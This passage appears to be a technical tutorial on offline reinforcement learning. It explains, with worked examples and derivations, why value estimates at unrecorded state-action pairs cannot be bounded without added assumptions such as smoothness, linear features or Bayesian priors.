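Li and colleagues also distinguish unseen actions from unseen states. They write that during training, a learner can at least evaluate the Q-values of unfamiliar actions at recorded states, whereas it has no information about rewards at unfamiliar states. The learner can compute a number for (A, leave) because A is in the dataset, but that number isn't informative, since the low and high worlds differ at that pair.

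### Does a limit on rewards bound the error?

The value of leaving must lie between 0 and 10, so any estimate in that range is off by at most 10, even if leaving was never sampled. Kumar and colleagues use a similar figure in their analysis of CQL. Where the count is zero, they replace 1/√|D(s,a)| with a large finite number that is at least 2R_max/(1−γ).

That minimum is the full width of the prior range, because values in their setting lie between −R_max/(1−γ) and R_max/(1−γ). With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.9, it is 20. (The three-state example has a range of only 10 because its rewards cannot be negative.)

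The entry keeps the formula finite, and any sufficiently large number would do. It isn't an estimate of the error, because the CQL bound multiplies it by other constants. In the three-state example, these constants come to about 57, so the bound on a single backup at a zero count would be at least 57 × 20, or about 1,140, even though no two possible values in that problem differ by more than 20. In the proof, the entry applies only to pairs at unrecorded states, such as Z, because the CQL paper assumes that every action occurs at every recorded state.

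The prior range, however, does not depend on the data. If all 200 transitions were deleted, the guess with the smallest worst-case error would still be 5. Assumptions such as smoothness, linearity, or a Bayesian prior can narrow the range or make some values in it more probable, but they also have to come from outside the data.

Without a limit on rewards, the value error has no bound. Suppose that in the high world, leaving and every step in Z give a reward of M, for any positive M. Leaving is then worth 10M in the high world and 0 in the low world, so any estimate has at least a 50% chance of being off by at least 5M in one of them. With M = 200,000, that is an error of at least one million. The 200 transitions are the same for every M, so they cannot rule out an M large enough to make the error exceed any proposed bound.

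### What an algorithm returns at an unseen pair

An algorithm still has to produce some number. In tabular Q-learning it is easy to see where the number comes from. The algorithm repeatedly draws a transition (s, a, r, s′) from the dataset and updates one entry of its table:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α ( r + γ max Q(s′,a′) )

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the old value towards the new one, and the maximum is over all actions a′ at s′. Each update changes only the entry for the drawn pair. The algorithm never draws (A, leave), so that entry keeps its initial value however long training lasts.

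This is why the substitute MDP in Theorem 1 of Fujimoto and colleagues pays an unseen pair's initial value once and then stops. The error at (A, leave) therefore depends on the programmer's choice of starting table and on which world is the true one:

| Initial value of (A, leave) | Error in the low world | Error in the high world |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

In a neural network, an update at one pair changes weights that also affect the outputs at others, so the network's value for leaving may change a lot during training. But this change depends on the recorded transitions, which have the same distribution in both worlds, so the proof also applies to the trained network.

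Fujimoto and colleagues give a small example of what can happen when a method estimates the value of a missing pair from other pairs. The method is kernel-based reinforcement learning, which values an action in a state by averaging the recorded outcomes of the same action, with more weight on nearby states. The process has two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₀ and a₁. Taking a₁ at s₀ gives a reward of 1, and every other pair gives 0. The batch contains two transitions from the best policy, one where a₁ leads from s₀ to s₁ and one where a₀ leads from s₁ back to s₀.

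Each action has only one recorded outcome, so the method gives it the same value in both states. With γ = 0.9, that value is 5.26 for a₁ and 4.74 for a₀. Both are correct at the recorded pairs, but the method also assigns 5.26 to a₁ in s₁, where its reward is 0 and its true value is at most 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74. The resulting policy takes a₁ in both states, although the data came entirely from optimal behaviour. The batch would have contained the same two transitions if the reward for a₁ in s₁ had also been 1.

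### Pairs missing by chance

So far, the behaviour policy never left A. Suppose instead that it leaves with a known probability p on each of n independent visits. The probability that the data contain no departure is then (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.01, this is about 37% after 100 visits and 0.7% after 500. A 95% chance of at least one departure requires 299 visits. Even then, a single departure would give a useless reward bound of 1.36.

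When a behaviour policy has many rare actions, the data will probably miss some of them. If it chooses among 100 actions with probability 1% each, 100 draws miss about 37 of them on average, and 500 draws miss fewer than one. Li, Munos and Szepesvári prove that with K actions and at most √K draws, some target policy has a worst-case squared error of at least a fixed fraction of R_max². For example, with 10,000 actions, the 100 least likely actions under any behaviour policy have a total probability of at most 1%, so there is at least a 37% chance that 100 draws contain none of them. For a target policy that takes only those actions, their formula gives a worst-case root-mean-square error of at least 0.30 R_max.

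A guarantee made before data collection can therefore improve with n, even for a rare action. But it is an average over all possible datasets, including those that contain the action. Once the collected dataset lacks the action, only datasets that lack it are relevant, and these are equally probable in environments that differ only at that action. The table compares the two cases for a one-step problem with rewards between 0 and 1, a behaviour policy that leaves 1% of the time and a target policy that always leaves. Both error columns include only the error due to missing actions.

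| Draws | Probability that leaving is absent | Smallest worst-case error before the draws (root mean square) | Smallest worst-case error if leaving is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.04 | 0.5 |

If p is known, the standard way to correct for uneven sampling is importance weighting, which multiplies each recorded reward by the target policy's probability of the action divided by the behaviour policy's. For a target policy that always leaves, each recorded departure gets a weight of 1/0.01 = 100 and each stay gets 0. The estimate is the average of the weighted rewards over all draws. Li, Munos and Szepesvári note that this estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible datasets equals the true value.

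With 100 draws, however, the data contain no departure 37% of the time, and the estimator then returns 0 whether leaving pays 0 or 1. If the data contain two departures that each paid 1, it returns 2, more than any possible reward. These errors cancel on average across datasets, but that doesn't help someone who has only one dataset. Li, Munos and Szepesvári also analyse a simpler estimator, which uses the average recorded reward of each action and also assigns 0 to an action with no samples.

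An analyst can therefore use the known probability p to work out how soon leaving should appear in the data, but not what leaving is worth. Wang and colleagues treat these two questions separately in their method for choosing between models of a game. They use the known sampling probabilities to check whether a combination of actions could have appeared in the log, and the counts to compute confidence intervals. A combination that never appeared gets the whole range from 0 to 1, even if its sampling probability was positive.

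## Can the value of a well-sampled pair be wrong as well?

The dataset contains 100 transitions from (B, go), all with the correct reward (0) and next state (A). The estimated value of (B, go) can still be badly wrong, because it includes all the reward the target policy collects after reaching A.

If a policy always leaves A and leaving has value q, going from B is worth 0 + 0.9q. Since q can be anywhere from 0 to 10, going can be worth anything from 0 to 9. By the two-world argument, every estimate of this value has a worst-case error of at least 4.5, however often the data contain (B, go).

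For a policy that always stays at A, going is worth 4.5 in both worlds, and the data are enough to estimate that value. So what the target policy does next determines whether a gap in the data affects the value of a recorded pair.

### How the error passes from one pair to the next

Fujimoto and colleagues call this effect extrapolation error and derive an exact formula for it when the values are in a table. Write ε(s,a) for the true value of a pair minus the value computed from the data:

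ε(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − Q̂^π(s,a)

A positive ε means that the estimate is too low. Each value satisfies its own Bellman equation, one with the true reward and transitions and one with the estimates:

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′)

Q̂^π(s,a) = r̂(s,a) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s,a) V̂^π(s′)

As before, V(s′) is the average of Q(s′,a′) over the target policy's actions at s′. In the first equation, we can replace V^π(s′) with V̂^π(s′) plus the average of ε(s′,a′) over the same actions. Subtracting the second equation then gives

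ε(s,a) = e(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) π(a′|s′) ε(s′,a′)

where the sum is over all next pairs and

e(s,a) = r(s,a) − r̂(s,a) + γ Σ (P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)) V̂^π(s′)

The count-based bound limits the term e(s,a), the error of a single backup, at recorded pairs. The other term is the discounted average error at the pairs that come next. Even a large count of (s,a) has no effect on the errors at those pairs.

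In the version by Fujimoto and colleagues, the reward is a fixed function of the state, action and next state, so one-step errors come only from the transition probabilities. The version here also allows noisy rewards. At an unseen pair, the one-step error is the gap between the true backup and the pair's initial table value.

### Adding up the errors along the policy's path

The formula has ε on both sides, but we can solve it. List all the pairs and let P^π be the matrix whose entry for the pairs (s,a) and (s′,a′) is P(s′|s,a)π(a′|s′), the probability that the second pair directly follows the first. With ε and e as columns of numbers and I as the identity matrix, the formula becomes ε = e + γP^π ε, so

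ε = (I − γP^π)^(-1) e = e + γP^π e + γ²(P^π)² e + …

The value error at a pair is therefore a discounted sum of one-step errors along the path that the target policy takes from there. The first term is the pair's own one-step error, the second is the average one-step error at the next pair, and so on. Each row of the inverse matrix gives the expected discounted number of visits to every pair, and these add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 in the example. So if no one-step error is larger than 0.1, no value error is larger than 1.

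*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) expands a similar inequality with the same kind of matrix. The result is a discounted sum of uncertainty penalties along the path of the best policy.

The visits in this sum follow the true transition probabilities and the target policy. When a neural network learns the values, however, its training usually weights errors by how often each pair occurs in the dataset. A pair that makes up one in 10,000 recorded transitions has little influence on the fit, even if the target policy visits it at every step. Fujimoto and colleagues call this a training mismatch. They note that training can give more weight to the pairs the policy favours, but this doesn't help if those pairs are missing from the data.

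If the one-step errors at all recorded pairs are zero, the sum has a simpler form. Let τ be the number of steps before the policy first reaches an unseen pair. Then

ε(s,a) = E[ γ^τ × (value error at that first unseen pair) ]

For a policy that always leaves A, the path from (B, go) reaches the unseen pair (A, leave) after one step, so the value error at (B, go) is 0.9 times the error at (A, leave). More recorded steps before the unseen pair reduce the error by an amount that depends on the discount factor. If the first unseen pair is 30 steps away and could have any value in the prior range, the value of the starting pair is uncertain by about 0.42 on a scale of 0 to 10 with γ = 0.9, and by about 74 on a scale of 0 to 100 with γ = 0.99.

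### A policy that leaves 10% of the time

Now let the policy leave A with probability 0.1 on each visit and otherwise stay. Staying pays 0.5 and leads back to A, so

V(A) = 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.9 V(A)) + 0.1q

Collecting the V(A) terms gives 0.19 V(A) = 0.45 + 0.1q, and therefore

V(A) = (0.45 + 0.1q) / 0.19

V(A) is 2.37 if leaving is worth 0 and 7.63 if leaving is worth 10. More than half of the prior range remains possible, even though the policy chooses a recorded action nine times out of ten. This makes the values of the recorded pairs uncertain too. Staying is worth between 2.63 and 7.37, and going from B is worth between 2.13 and 6.87.

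The effect is this large because the policy could leave on every visit. If it leaves with probability p each time, the share of the prior range left open at A is p/(1 − γ(1−p)). The table gives this share for γ = 0.9.

| Chance of leaving per visit | V(A) if leaving is worth 0 | V(A) if leaving is worth 10 | Share of prior range left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 4.95 | 5.05 | 1% |
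| 1% | 4.54 | 5.46 | 9% |
| 10% | 2.37 | 7.63 | 53% |
| 50% | 0.45 | 9.55 | 91% |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 100% |

The chance that a policy leaves the dataset is negligible only if it is much smaller than 1−γ. With γ = 0.99, if the policy leaves on 1% of its visits, the value can still lie anywhere in an interval about half as wide as the prior range, because rewards a hundred steps away still count for a lot.

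### When the error stays contained

The unrolled sum gives no weight to pairs that the target policy never reaches, so unseen pairs cause no error in evaluating a policy that keeps to recorded pairs. Fujimoto and colleagues call such a policy batch-constrained, meaning that every pair it visits with positive probability occurs in the data.

"Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration" proves that in a deterministic problem, where each action in a given state always has the same result, a policy's values are free of extrapolation error for all reward functions if and only if the policy is batch-constrained, meaning that the dataset contains every state-action pair the policy visits. One recorded transition per pair is enough, because it shows the only possible next state. The theorem needs the phrase "for all reward functions" because under a particular reward function, the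 initial table value of a missing pair can happen to be right, as zero is for leaving in the low world.

A batch-constrained policy might not exist, because a recorded action can lead to a state with no recorded actions, where any choice is outside the data. Fujimoto and colleagues define a coherent batch as one in which every recorded next state also has a recorded action, unless the process ends in that state. In a deterministic problem with a coherent batch, a batch-constrained policy exists from any recorded starting state. They note that data collected in continuous runs always meet this condition, but a run that stops early in a state with no recorded action violates it. The runs in the example stop at A, where the data contain "stay", so the batch is coherent.

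A learner can enforce the constraint by changing one step of Q-learning so that it takes the maximum only over actions recorded at the next state.

Staying is the only candidate at A, so the initial value of leaving never enters an update. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in deterministic problems with a coherent batch, this version converges to the values of the best batch-constrained policy. These values can be correct even if an unrecorded action would have been better.

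The 100 rewards from staying are noisy, so their average can still be wrong. If they average 0.52, the estimated value of always staying is 5.2 instead of 5, because the error of 0.02 recurs at every step. A learner that knew staying always leads back to A could turn the reward bound of 0.136 into a value bound of 1.36. With 10,000 stays, the value bound would fall to about 0.14.

### When transitions are random

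Random transitions weaken the result because the estimated probabilities at recorded pairs still contain sampling error. Fujimoto and colleagues show that the value error is zero for all reward functions only if the estimated transition probabilities exactly match the true ones at every state-action pair the policy reaches. An exact match may take infinitely many samples.

The second problem is that a recorded action can lead to an unrecorded state. Suppose staying leads to Z 1% of the time and back to A otherwise. There is a 37% chance that all 100 recorded stays return to A. The learner would then conclude that always staying keeps the policy within the data and is worth 5. Its true value satisfies

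V(A) = 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.99 V(A) + 0.01z)

where z is the value of being in Z. As z goes from 0 to 10, V(A) goes from 4.59 to 5.41, so the estimate could be off by 0.41. With γ = 0.99, the estimate would be 50 and the true value could be anywhere from about 25 to 75.

In a deterministic problem, a learner can check whether a policy is batch-constrained by following it through the recorded transitions. With random transitions, the learner can't rule out an outcome that the sample missed. More recorded stays would almost certainly include the transition to Z eventually, but they would not show the reward at Z.

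### Policies that rarely leave well-sampled pairs

The 2022 paper by Kumar and colleagues gives a bound for policies that mostly stay on well-sampled pairs. A pair is well sampled if it makes up at least a share b of the dataset. During backups, the learner treats the value of every other pair as zero. A policy is "covered" if its expected discounted number of steps at those other pairs is at most a small number U(b).

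Let J(π) be the policy's true average value from the starting states and Ĵ(π) the learner's estimate. For a covered policy, Kumar and colleagues' lemma bounds the average size of the error over possible datasets:

E|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≲ √( C|S|Hι/N ) + C|S|Hι/N + U(b)

Here N is the number of transitions, |S| the number of states, H the horizon 1/(1−γ), and ι stands for logarithmic factors. The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". C is the concentrability coefficient, which is larger when the data cover a policy's state-action pairs less well. The paper defines C for the optimal policy, but the lemma's proof requires a coefficient for the target policy.

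The first two terms are sampling error and shrink as N grows. U(b) comes from replacing unknown values with zero, and for a fixed threshold and policy it doesn't depend on N. The lemma assumes that the discounted rewards along any path add up to at most 1, so each replacement adds an error of at most 1, and U(b) bounds the discounted number of replacements.

We can apply this last term to the example by dividing all rewards by 10 and starting at A. A policy that leaves on 0.1% of its visits spends about 0.099 discounted steps at (A, leave) and in Z, so U(b) must be at least 0.099. The true error from scoring leaving as zero is at most about 0.0099, a tenth of that. The lemma is looser because it adds a possible error of 1 for every later step in Z, although all the rewards after leaving total at most 1. For a policy that leaves on 10% of its visits, U(b) must be at least 5.3, which makes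 the bound useless because no value in the rescaled problem exceeds 1.

### Why taking a maximum favours errors that are too high

So far, the target policy has been fixed, and errors at unseen pairs could raise or lower the estimates. A learner that searches for the best policy takes a maximum over actions, which favours estimates that are too high. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that extrapolation error need not raise estimates on average, but that maximisation can still turn it into persistent overestimation.

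Suppose leaving A is truly worth 4, so staying, which is worth 5, is better. The learner's guess for leaving is equally likely to be 2 or 6, so its average error is zero. The table shows how each guess affects the maximising backup when the estimates for the recorded pairs are exact apart from any error the guess introduces.

| | Guess of 2 | Guess of 6 | Average | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
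| (A, leave) | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Maximum at A | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| (A, stay) | 5 | 5.9 | 5.45 | 5 |
| (B, go) | 4.5 | 5.4 | 4.95 | 4.5 |

If the guess is 2, it doesn't affect the maximum, and all the recorded pairs get the right values. If the guess is 6, it becomes the maximum, and the backups carry the error to both recorded pairs. The value of staying rises to 0.5 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.9, even though its reward and next state are exactly right. The learner also chooses the wrong policy, leaving A for a return of 4 when it could have had 5.

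The problem gets worse with more unseen actions, because only one guess has to be too high. If A had ten unseen actions, each truly worth 4 and each with an independent guess equally likely to be 2 or 6, the chance of at least one 6 would be 99.9%. The average estimate of the maximum would be almost 6, even though each guess is unbiased. Maximising over noisy estimates of recorded actions also causes overestimation, but that noise shrinks as the dataset includes more samples of each action.

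Maximisation also undermines the condition that limits the error, because the actions with the highest estimates are often unseen ones, and choosing them moves the learned policy away from the recorded pairs. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) likewise attributes overestimation at other pairs to inflated estimates for unfamiliar next actions. Its error formula resembles the one above but compares the learned values with those of the best policy, so it also includes the effect of the two policies choosing different actions. That effect would remain even if the rewards and transitions were estimated perfectly.

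One way to reduce the bias is to train two value estimates and use the lower one for each action. If the two estimates for leaving are independent and each is equally likely to be 2 or 6, the lower one is 6 only a quarter of the time, so the average maximum at A falls from 5.5 to 5.25. Fujimoto and colleagues' algorithm BCQ uses a softer version, a weighted average of the two estimates with more weight on the lower. Either version reduces the bias only to the extent that the two estimates differ. If both networks learn from the same transitions and both estimate 6 for leaving, the lower estimate is still 6.

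## Which added assumptions give a bound at unseen pairs?

In the two-world proof, leaving A could be worth anything from 0 to 10. An obvious objection is that learned models generalise, meaning they often predict well for inputs missing from their training data. For example, in *MOPO* (2020), Yu, Thomas and colleagues took recordings of a simulated two-legged robot learning to run, replaced the rewards with new ones for jumping, and trained a policy inside a neural-network model of the robot's movements. Under the new rewards, the best recorded run scored about 1,800. The trained policy averaged about 4,000, apparently by reaching states that weren't in the recordings.

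This doesn't contradict the proof. A robot whose joints locked above a certain height would have produced the same recordings if no recorded run reached that height. We don't expect the joints to lock because we assume the same physics applies a little higher up. Such an assumption sometimes lets a learner bound the error at an unseen pair, but the data can test only part of the assumption.

### Smoothness between actions

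Suppose the action is a drug dose between 0 and 1, and the reward also lies between 0 and 1. The dataset contains 100 patients at dose 0.5 and none at dose 0.8. Assume that the mean reward changes by at most L per unit of dose:

|r(a) − r(a′)| ≤ L |a − a′|

Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz continuous, and L is its Lipschitz constant. If we use the average reward at dose 0.5 as our estimate for dose 0.8, then

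error at 0.8 ≤ sampling error at 0.5 + L × distance

With L = 2, the bound is 0.136 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.736, at 95% confidence.

This bound is valid but weak. If the recorded rewards average 0.52, the interval for dose 0.8 runs from −0.22 to 1.26, which is wider than the range of possible rewards. If they average 0.9, the interval rules out mean rewards below 0.16. A million patients at dose 0.5 would shrink the sampling error to 0.0014, but the 0.6 that comes from the gap between the doses would remain. To reduce it, we need a recorded dose closer to 0.8 or a reason to believe that L is smaller.

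The data can show that L is too small. Suppose 100 patients at dose 0.5 average 0.1 and another 100 at dose 0.6 average 0.8. Even if both averages are off by the full 0.136, the true means differ by at least 0.428 over a distance of 0.1. The slope between the two doses is then at least 4.28, so L = 2 is too small.

But the data can never show that L is large enough. Suppose instead that the rewards at doses 0.5 and 0.6 both average 0.5. The average reward could be flat between these doses, or it could rise to 1 at dose 0.55 and fall back, which requires L = 10. No patient received a dose in between, so the data would be the same in both cases. Yu and colleagues consider a similar assumption, that the value function is Lipschitz, and call it "generally impossible to verify in our setting".

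Smoothness is often plausible in physical systems. Duan and Wainwright (2024), in *Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning?*, argue that a slightly different motor force should not throw a robot far off its path, and that a slightly different dose should not make a treatment much less safe. They use a related condition, that small changes to a policy cause proportionally small changes in later outcomes. If a learner also starts with a good enough estimate, its policy's shortfall can shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, so reaching a shortfall of 0.01 takes around 100 samples instead of 10,000. However, L might be enormous near a drug's toxic threshold or when a car is driving next to a cliff, which is where the error matters most.

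Smoothness also requires a measure of distance. There is an obvious distance between two doses, but not between staying at A and leaving A. Setting the distance between those two actions at 0.3, for example, is another assumption.

### Smoothness over many steps

To bound a value, we need to limit how fast the next state changes as well as how fast rewards change, because two similar actions can have similar immediate rewards but lead to very different states. Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues, in *Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, assume both limits and derive a lower bound on the total reward of a planned sequence of T actions.

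Their method builds a "broken" trajectory out of recorded transitions. For each planned action, it picks a recorded transition that used the same action. The transitions don't quite join up, because each one starts some distance from where the previous one ended. If r_t is the recorded reward at step t and d_t is the gap before that step, then

true total reward ≥ Σ ( r_t − L_{T−t} d_t ), for t = 0 to T − 1

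L_N = L_ρ ( 1 + L_f + L_f² + … + L_f^(N−1) )

L_ρ limits how fast the reward changes with the state, and L_f limits how fast the next state changes with the current one. A gap of d in the state can change the current reward by up to L_ρ d. It can also shift the next state by up to L_f d, which can change the next reward by up to L_ρ L_f d, and so on for the N remaining steps.

The bound therefore depends heavily on L_f. The table shows the total deduction for 20 steps with a gap of 0.05 at every step and L_ρ = 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total reward can't exceed 20.

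| L_f | Total deduction for gaps |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 10.5 |
| 1.2 | 51 |

Small gaps in the data add little to the bound on value error when nearby states move closer together over time, but the bound is useless if the states move apart by 20% at each step.

Fonteneau and colleagues also prove that the best such bound falls short of the true total by at most a constant times the sample sparsity. Sample sparsity is the largest distance, over all actions and possible states, from a state to the nearest state where the dataset contains that action. The result assumes that transitions are deterministic, that the learner knows valid values of L_ρ and L_f, and that the dataset contains every action at least once. It assumes smoothness between states but not between actions, so recorded departures from states near A could bound the value of leaving A. If the dataset contains no departures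 from any state, the method cannot build a trajectory for leaving A.

*Model-Free Monte Carlo-like Policy Evaluation* (Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues, 2010) estimates a policy's expected return by averaging the rewards of several broken trajectories. Its bounds on the estimate's bias and variance also depend on Lipschitz constants and sparsity, and they require the policy itself to be smooth.

In one test in the 'min max' paper, a robot must get around a puddle with large negative rewards. One dataset covers the reachable area evenly. For a second dataset, Fonteneau and colleagues deleted the transitions with the large negative rewards, which left a gap. A bound computed with known Lipschitz constants still allows for a puddle in that gap. A learner that estimated the constants from the second dataset could miss the steep drop in reward at the puddle's edge and get a bound that is too optimistic.

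### Linearity in known features

A stronger assumption lets a learner use distant pairs as well as neighbours. Describe each pair by a list of d known numbers, called its feature vector φ(s,a), and assume that the mean reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀθ

The weights θ are unknown but the same for every pair. Each recorded reward is then r_i = φ_iᵀθ + η_i, where η_i is independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². Least squares estimates the weights as

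θ̂ = Λ⁻¹ Σ φ_i r_i, where Λ = Σ φ_i φ_iᵀ

Substituting for r_i and subtracting θ shows that the error in the weights is Λ⁻¹ Σ φ_i η_i. The error in the predicted reward at any pair with features φ is therefore

φᵀ(θ̂ − θ) = φᵀΛ⁻¹ Σ φ_i η_i

The noise terms are independent, so the variance of this error is σ²φᵀΛ⁻¹ΛΛ⁻¹φ, which simplifies to σ²φᵀΛ⁻¹φ. The typical size of the error is σ times the width

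√( φᵀΛ⁻¹φ )

This formula applies whether or not the pair is in the dataset. Suppose there are two features and all 100 samples have φ = (1, 0). An unseen pair with φ = (0.5, 0) has a width of √(0.25/100) = 0.05. Its mean reward is half that of the recorded pair, so its 95% error bound is half of 0.136, or 0.068. Without the linear assumption, a bound that tight would require 400 samples of the pair itself.

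An unseen pair with φ = (0.5, 0.5) has reward 0.5θ₁ + 0.5θ₂, but θ₂ is multiplied by zero in every recorded pair. Adding 2 to θ₂ therefore raises the unseen pair's reward by 1 without changing the data. The width has no finite value here because Λ has no inverse and this φ, unlike (0.5, 0), has a nonzero second component, which is the direction missing from the data.

*The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) uses a similar case with the axes swapped. All recorded feature vectors are parallel to (0, 1), and the true weights are either (1, 1) or (−1, 1). In a simplified version, two unseen actions have features (1, 1) and (−1, 1), so one has reward 2 and the other has reward 0, but the data don't determine which. A policy that picks each action with equal probability has average features of (0, 1), so its average reward is 1 under both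 weight vectors. With linearity, the data can therefore determine a policy's average reward even when the reward of each action it takes is unknown.

### What a ridge term adds

Software for linear regression often avoids the missing inverse by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix, λI, to Λ. This is ridge regression, and it pulls the estimated weights towards zero. With λ = 1, the matrix in the example becomes diagonal with entries 101 and 1, and the width at (0.5, 0.5) is

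√( 0.25/101 + 0.25/1 ) ≈ 0.50

The width is now finite, but nearly all of it comes from the 1 we added. The width would still be 0.50 with a million samples of (1, 0). Raising λ to 4 would reduce it to about 0.25, although we would have learned nothing new about θ₂.

To get an error bound from this width, we need to know how large the weights can be. Ridge regression estimates θ₂ as 0 here, which contributes an error of 0.5|θ₂| at the unseen pair, or 0.5 if θ₂ is 1 and 5 if θ₂ is 10. In general, the error from pulling the weights towards zero is at most √λ × ‖θ‖ × width, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. Raising λ from 1 to 4 halves the width here but doubles √λ, so the bound stays about the same. The figure of 0.50 therefore reflects an assumption about the size of the weights.

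A learner can check whether the data is missing any feature direction. The tutorial by Che states the usual condition, feature coverage, which requires the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ to exceed a positive constant. In the example, this average has eigenvalues 1 and 0, so the condition fails.

Linearity itself is harder to check. Suppose a dataset contains 50 patients at dose 0 and 50 at dose 1, and the features are a constant 1 and the dose. The width at dose 2 is only 0.32, but a straight line fits any two averages perfectly, so we can't detect a curve from these data. With more doses between 0 and 1, we could detect a curve in that range, but the reward might still drop sharply beyond dose 1.

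Small departures from linearity can also cause much larger losses in value. Golowich and Moitra measure these departures by the inherent Bellman error ε, the largest distance between a Bellman backup of a linear value function and the nearest linear function. They prove that the loss in the learned policy's value can grow with √ε, and that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. An ε of 0.0001 can therefore cause a loss on the order of 0.01.

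### Linearity over many steps

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the width from rewards to value estimates. They assume a linear MDP, in which the transition probabilities are also linear in the known features:

P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀμ(s′)

Here μ(s′) is an unknown vector for each next state s′. This assumption makes every Bellman backup linear in φ(s,a). For any function V, the average of V over next states is φ(s,a)ᵀ Σ μ(s′)V(s′), and the sum doesn't depend on the current pair (s,a). Adding the linear reward gives φ(s,a)ᵀw for some weight vector w.

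The problem has H steps and no discounting. Starting from the last step and working backwards, the learner uses ridge regression to predict the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. With λ = 1, Jin and colleagues prove that the error of each backup is at most

β √( φᵀΛ⁻¹φ ), where β = c d H √( log(2dHK/ξ) )

This bound holds for all pairs and steps at once, with probability at least 1 − ξ. K is the number of recorded trajectories, and c is a constant not specified in the theorem. The definition of a linear MDP also limits the length of each feature vector to 1 and the length of θ to √d, with a similar limit on μ. Without such limits, the ridge term could introduce an error of any size.

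For example, with 2 features, 10 steps, 100 trajectories, c = 1 and ξ = 0.05, β is about 67. If all 100 samples at some step have φ = (1, 0), the bound at that step is 6.7 for another pair with those features and 67 for a pair with φ = (0, 1), a direction missing from the samples. Total rewards lie between 0 and 10, so a bound of 67 is looser than the range already known.

Part of β comes from using the same transitions to compute both the value estimates and the next backup. Jin and colleagues show that splitting the trajectories into H groups, one for each step, reduces the factor d in β to √d. This tightens each bound for a given amount of data but adds no information about a direction missing from the dataset.

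Jin and colleagues call their guarantee "assumption-free" because it needs no assumption about coverage, but it still assumes a linear MDP. A table of separate states and actions is a special case in which every pair has its own feature, so no pair provides information about any other. The width is then 1/√(n + λ), where n is the number of times the pair appears in the dataset and λ is the ridge term. At an unseen pair, n = 0 and the width is 1/√λ, which depends only on the ridge term. Linearity helps at an unseen pair only if that pair shares features with recorded ones.

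### Prior distributions

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over possible rewards and transitions, the prior, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the probability of the data. Suppose the learner's prior treats the mean rewards of staying and leaving as independent. After the 100 recorded stays,

p(r_stay, r_leave | D) ∝ [ p(D | r_stay) p(r_stay) ] × p(r_leave)

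The data appear only in the first bracket, so the posterior for leaving equals its prior. For example, both mean rewards could have a uniform prior between 0 and 1, with a reward of 1 for 52 of the 100 stays and 0 for the rest. The posterior for staying then has a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.05. For leaving, the mean is still 0.5, and the central 95% of the posterior still runs from 0.025 to 0.975.

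This interval contains the true reward in 95% of worlds drawn from the prior, so it isn't an error bound in the earlier sense. In the high world, leaving has reward 1, and the interval misses it every time. A different prior would give a different interval from the same data.

The recorded stays can affect beliefs about leaving only if the prior links the two rewards. Suppose both have a normal prior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, and their correlation is ρ. After enough stays to show that staying pays 0.8, the posterior for leaving is as follows:

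| Assumed correlation ρ | Posterior mean for leaving | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| −0.9 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The learner becomes equally confident of very different rewards with correlations of 0.9 and −0.9. The data can't show which correlation is right, because the recorded stays have the same probability whatever the correlation is.

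If the dataset contains many different actions, a learner can estimate how strongly their rewards are correlated. To apply that estimate to an unrecorded action, it must assume the action resembles the recorded ones. This assumption may be reasonable if the action is missing by chance, but less so if people avoided it on purpose.

The linear width also has a Bayesian interpretation. Jin and colleagues note that ridge regression gives the posterior mean if the weights have a normal prior centred on zero and the noise is normal with variance 1. With λ = 1, the width is the posterior standard deviation of the prediction. At φ = (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.71 before any data and 0.50 after the 100 samples of (1, 0). The samples leave little uncertainty about θ₁, but the posterior for θ₂ still equals its prior.

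The same paper covers kernels, which assign a similarity to any two state-action pairs and allow infinitely many features. In Bayesian terms, this similarity is the assumed covariance between the values at the two pairs, so choosing a kernel that gives nearby pairs a high similarity is a probabilistic way to assume smoothness. Jin and colleagues' guarantee again requires a limit fixed in advance, this time on the size of the backup functions as measured by the kernel.

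### Learned estimates of model error

For neural networks, nobody knows suitable Lipschitz constants or features in advance, so many methods try to learn how wrong a model is at each pair. MOPO, the method that Yu and colleagues used for the jumping robot, trains a model of the transitions and then trains a policy on simulated experience from that model. To discourage the policy from exploiting the model's mistakes, it replaces each reward with

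r(s,a) − λu(s,a)

Here u(s,a) is an estimate of the model's error and λ is now the weight of the deduction. Yu and colleagues prove that a policy's return in this penalised model is never higher than its true return. The proof assumes that u is an "admissible error estimator", meaning that

distance between predicted and true next-state distributions ≤ u(s,a), for every s and a

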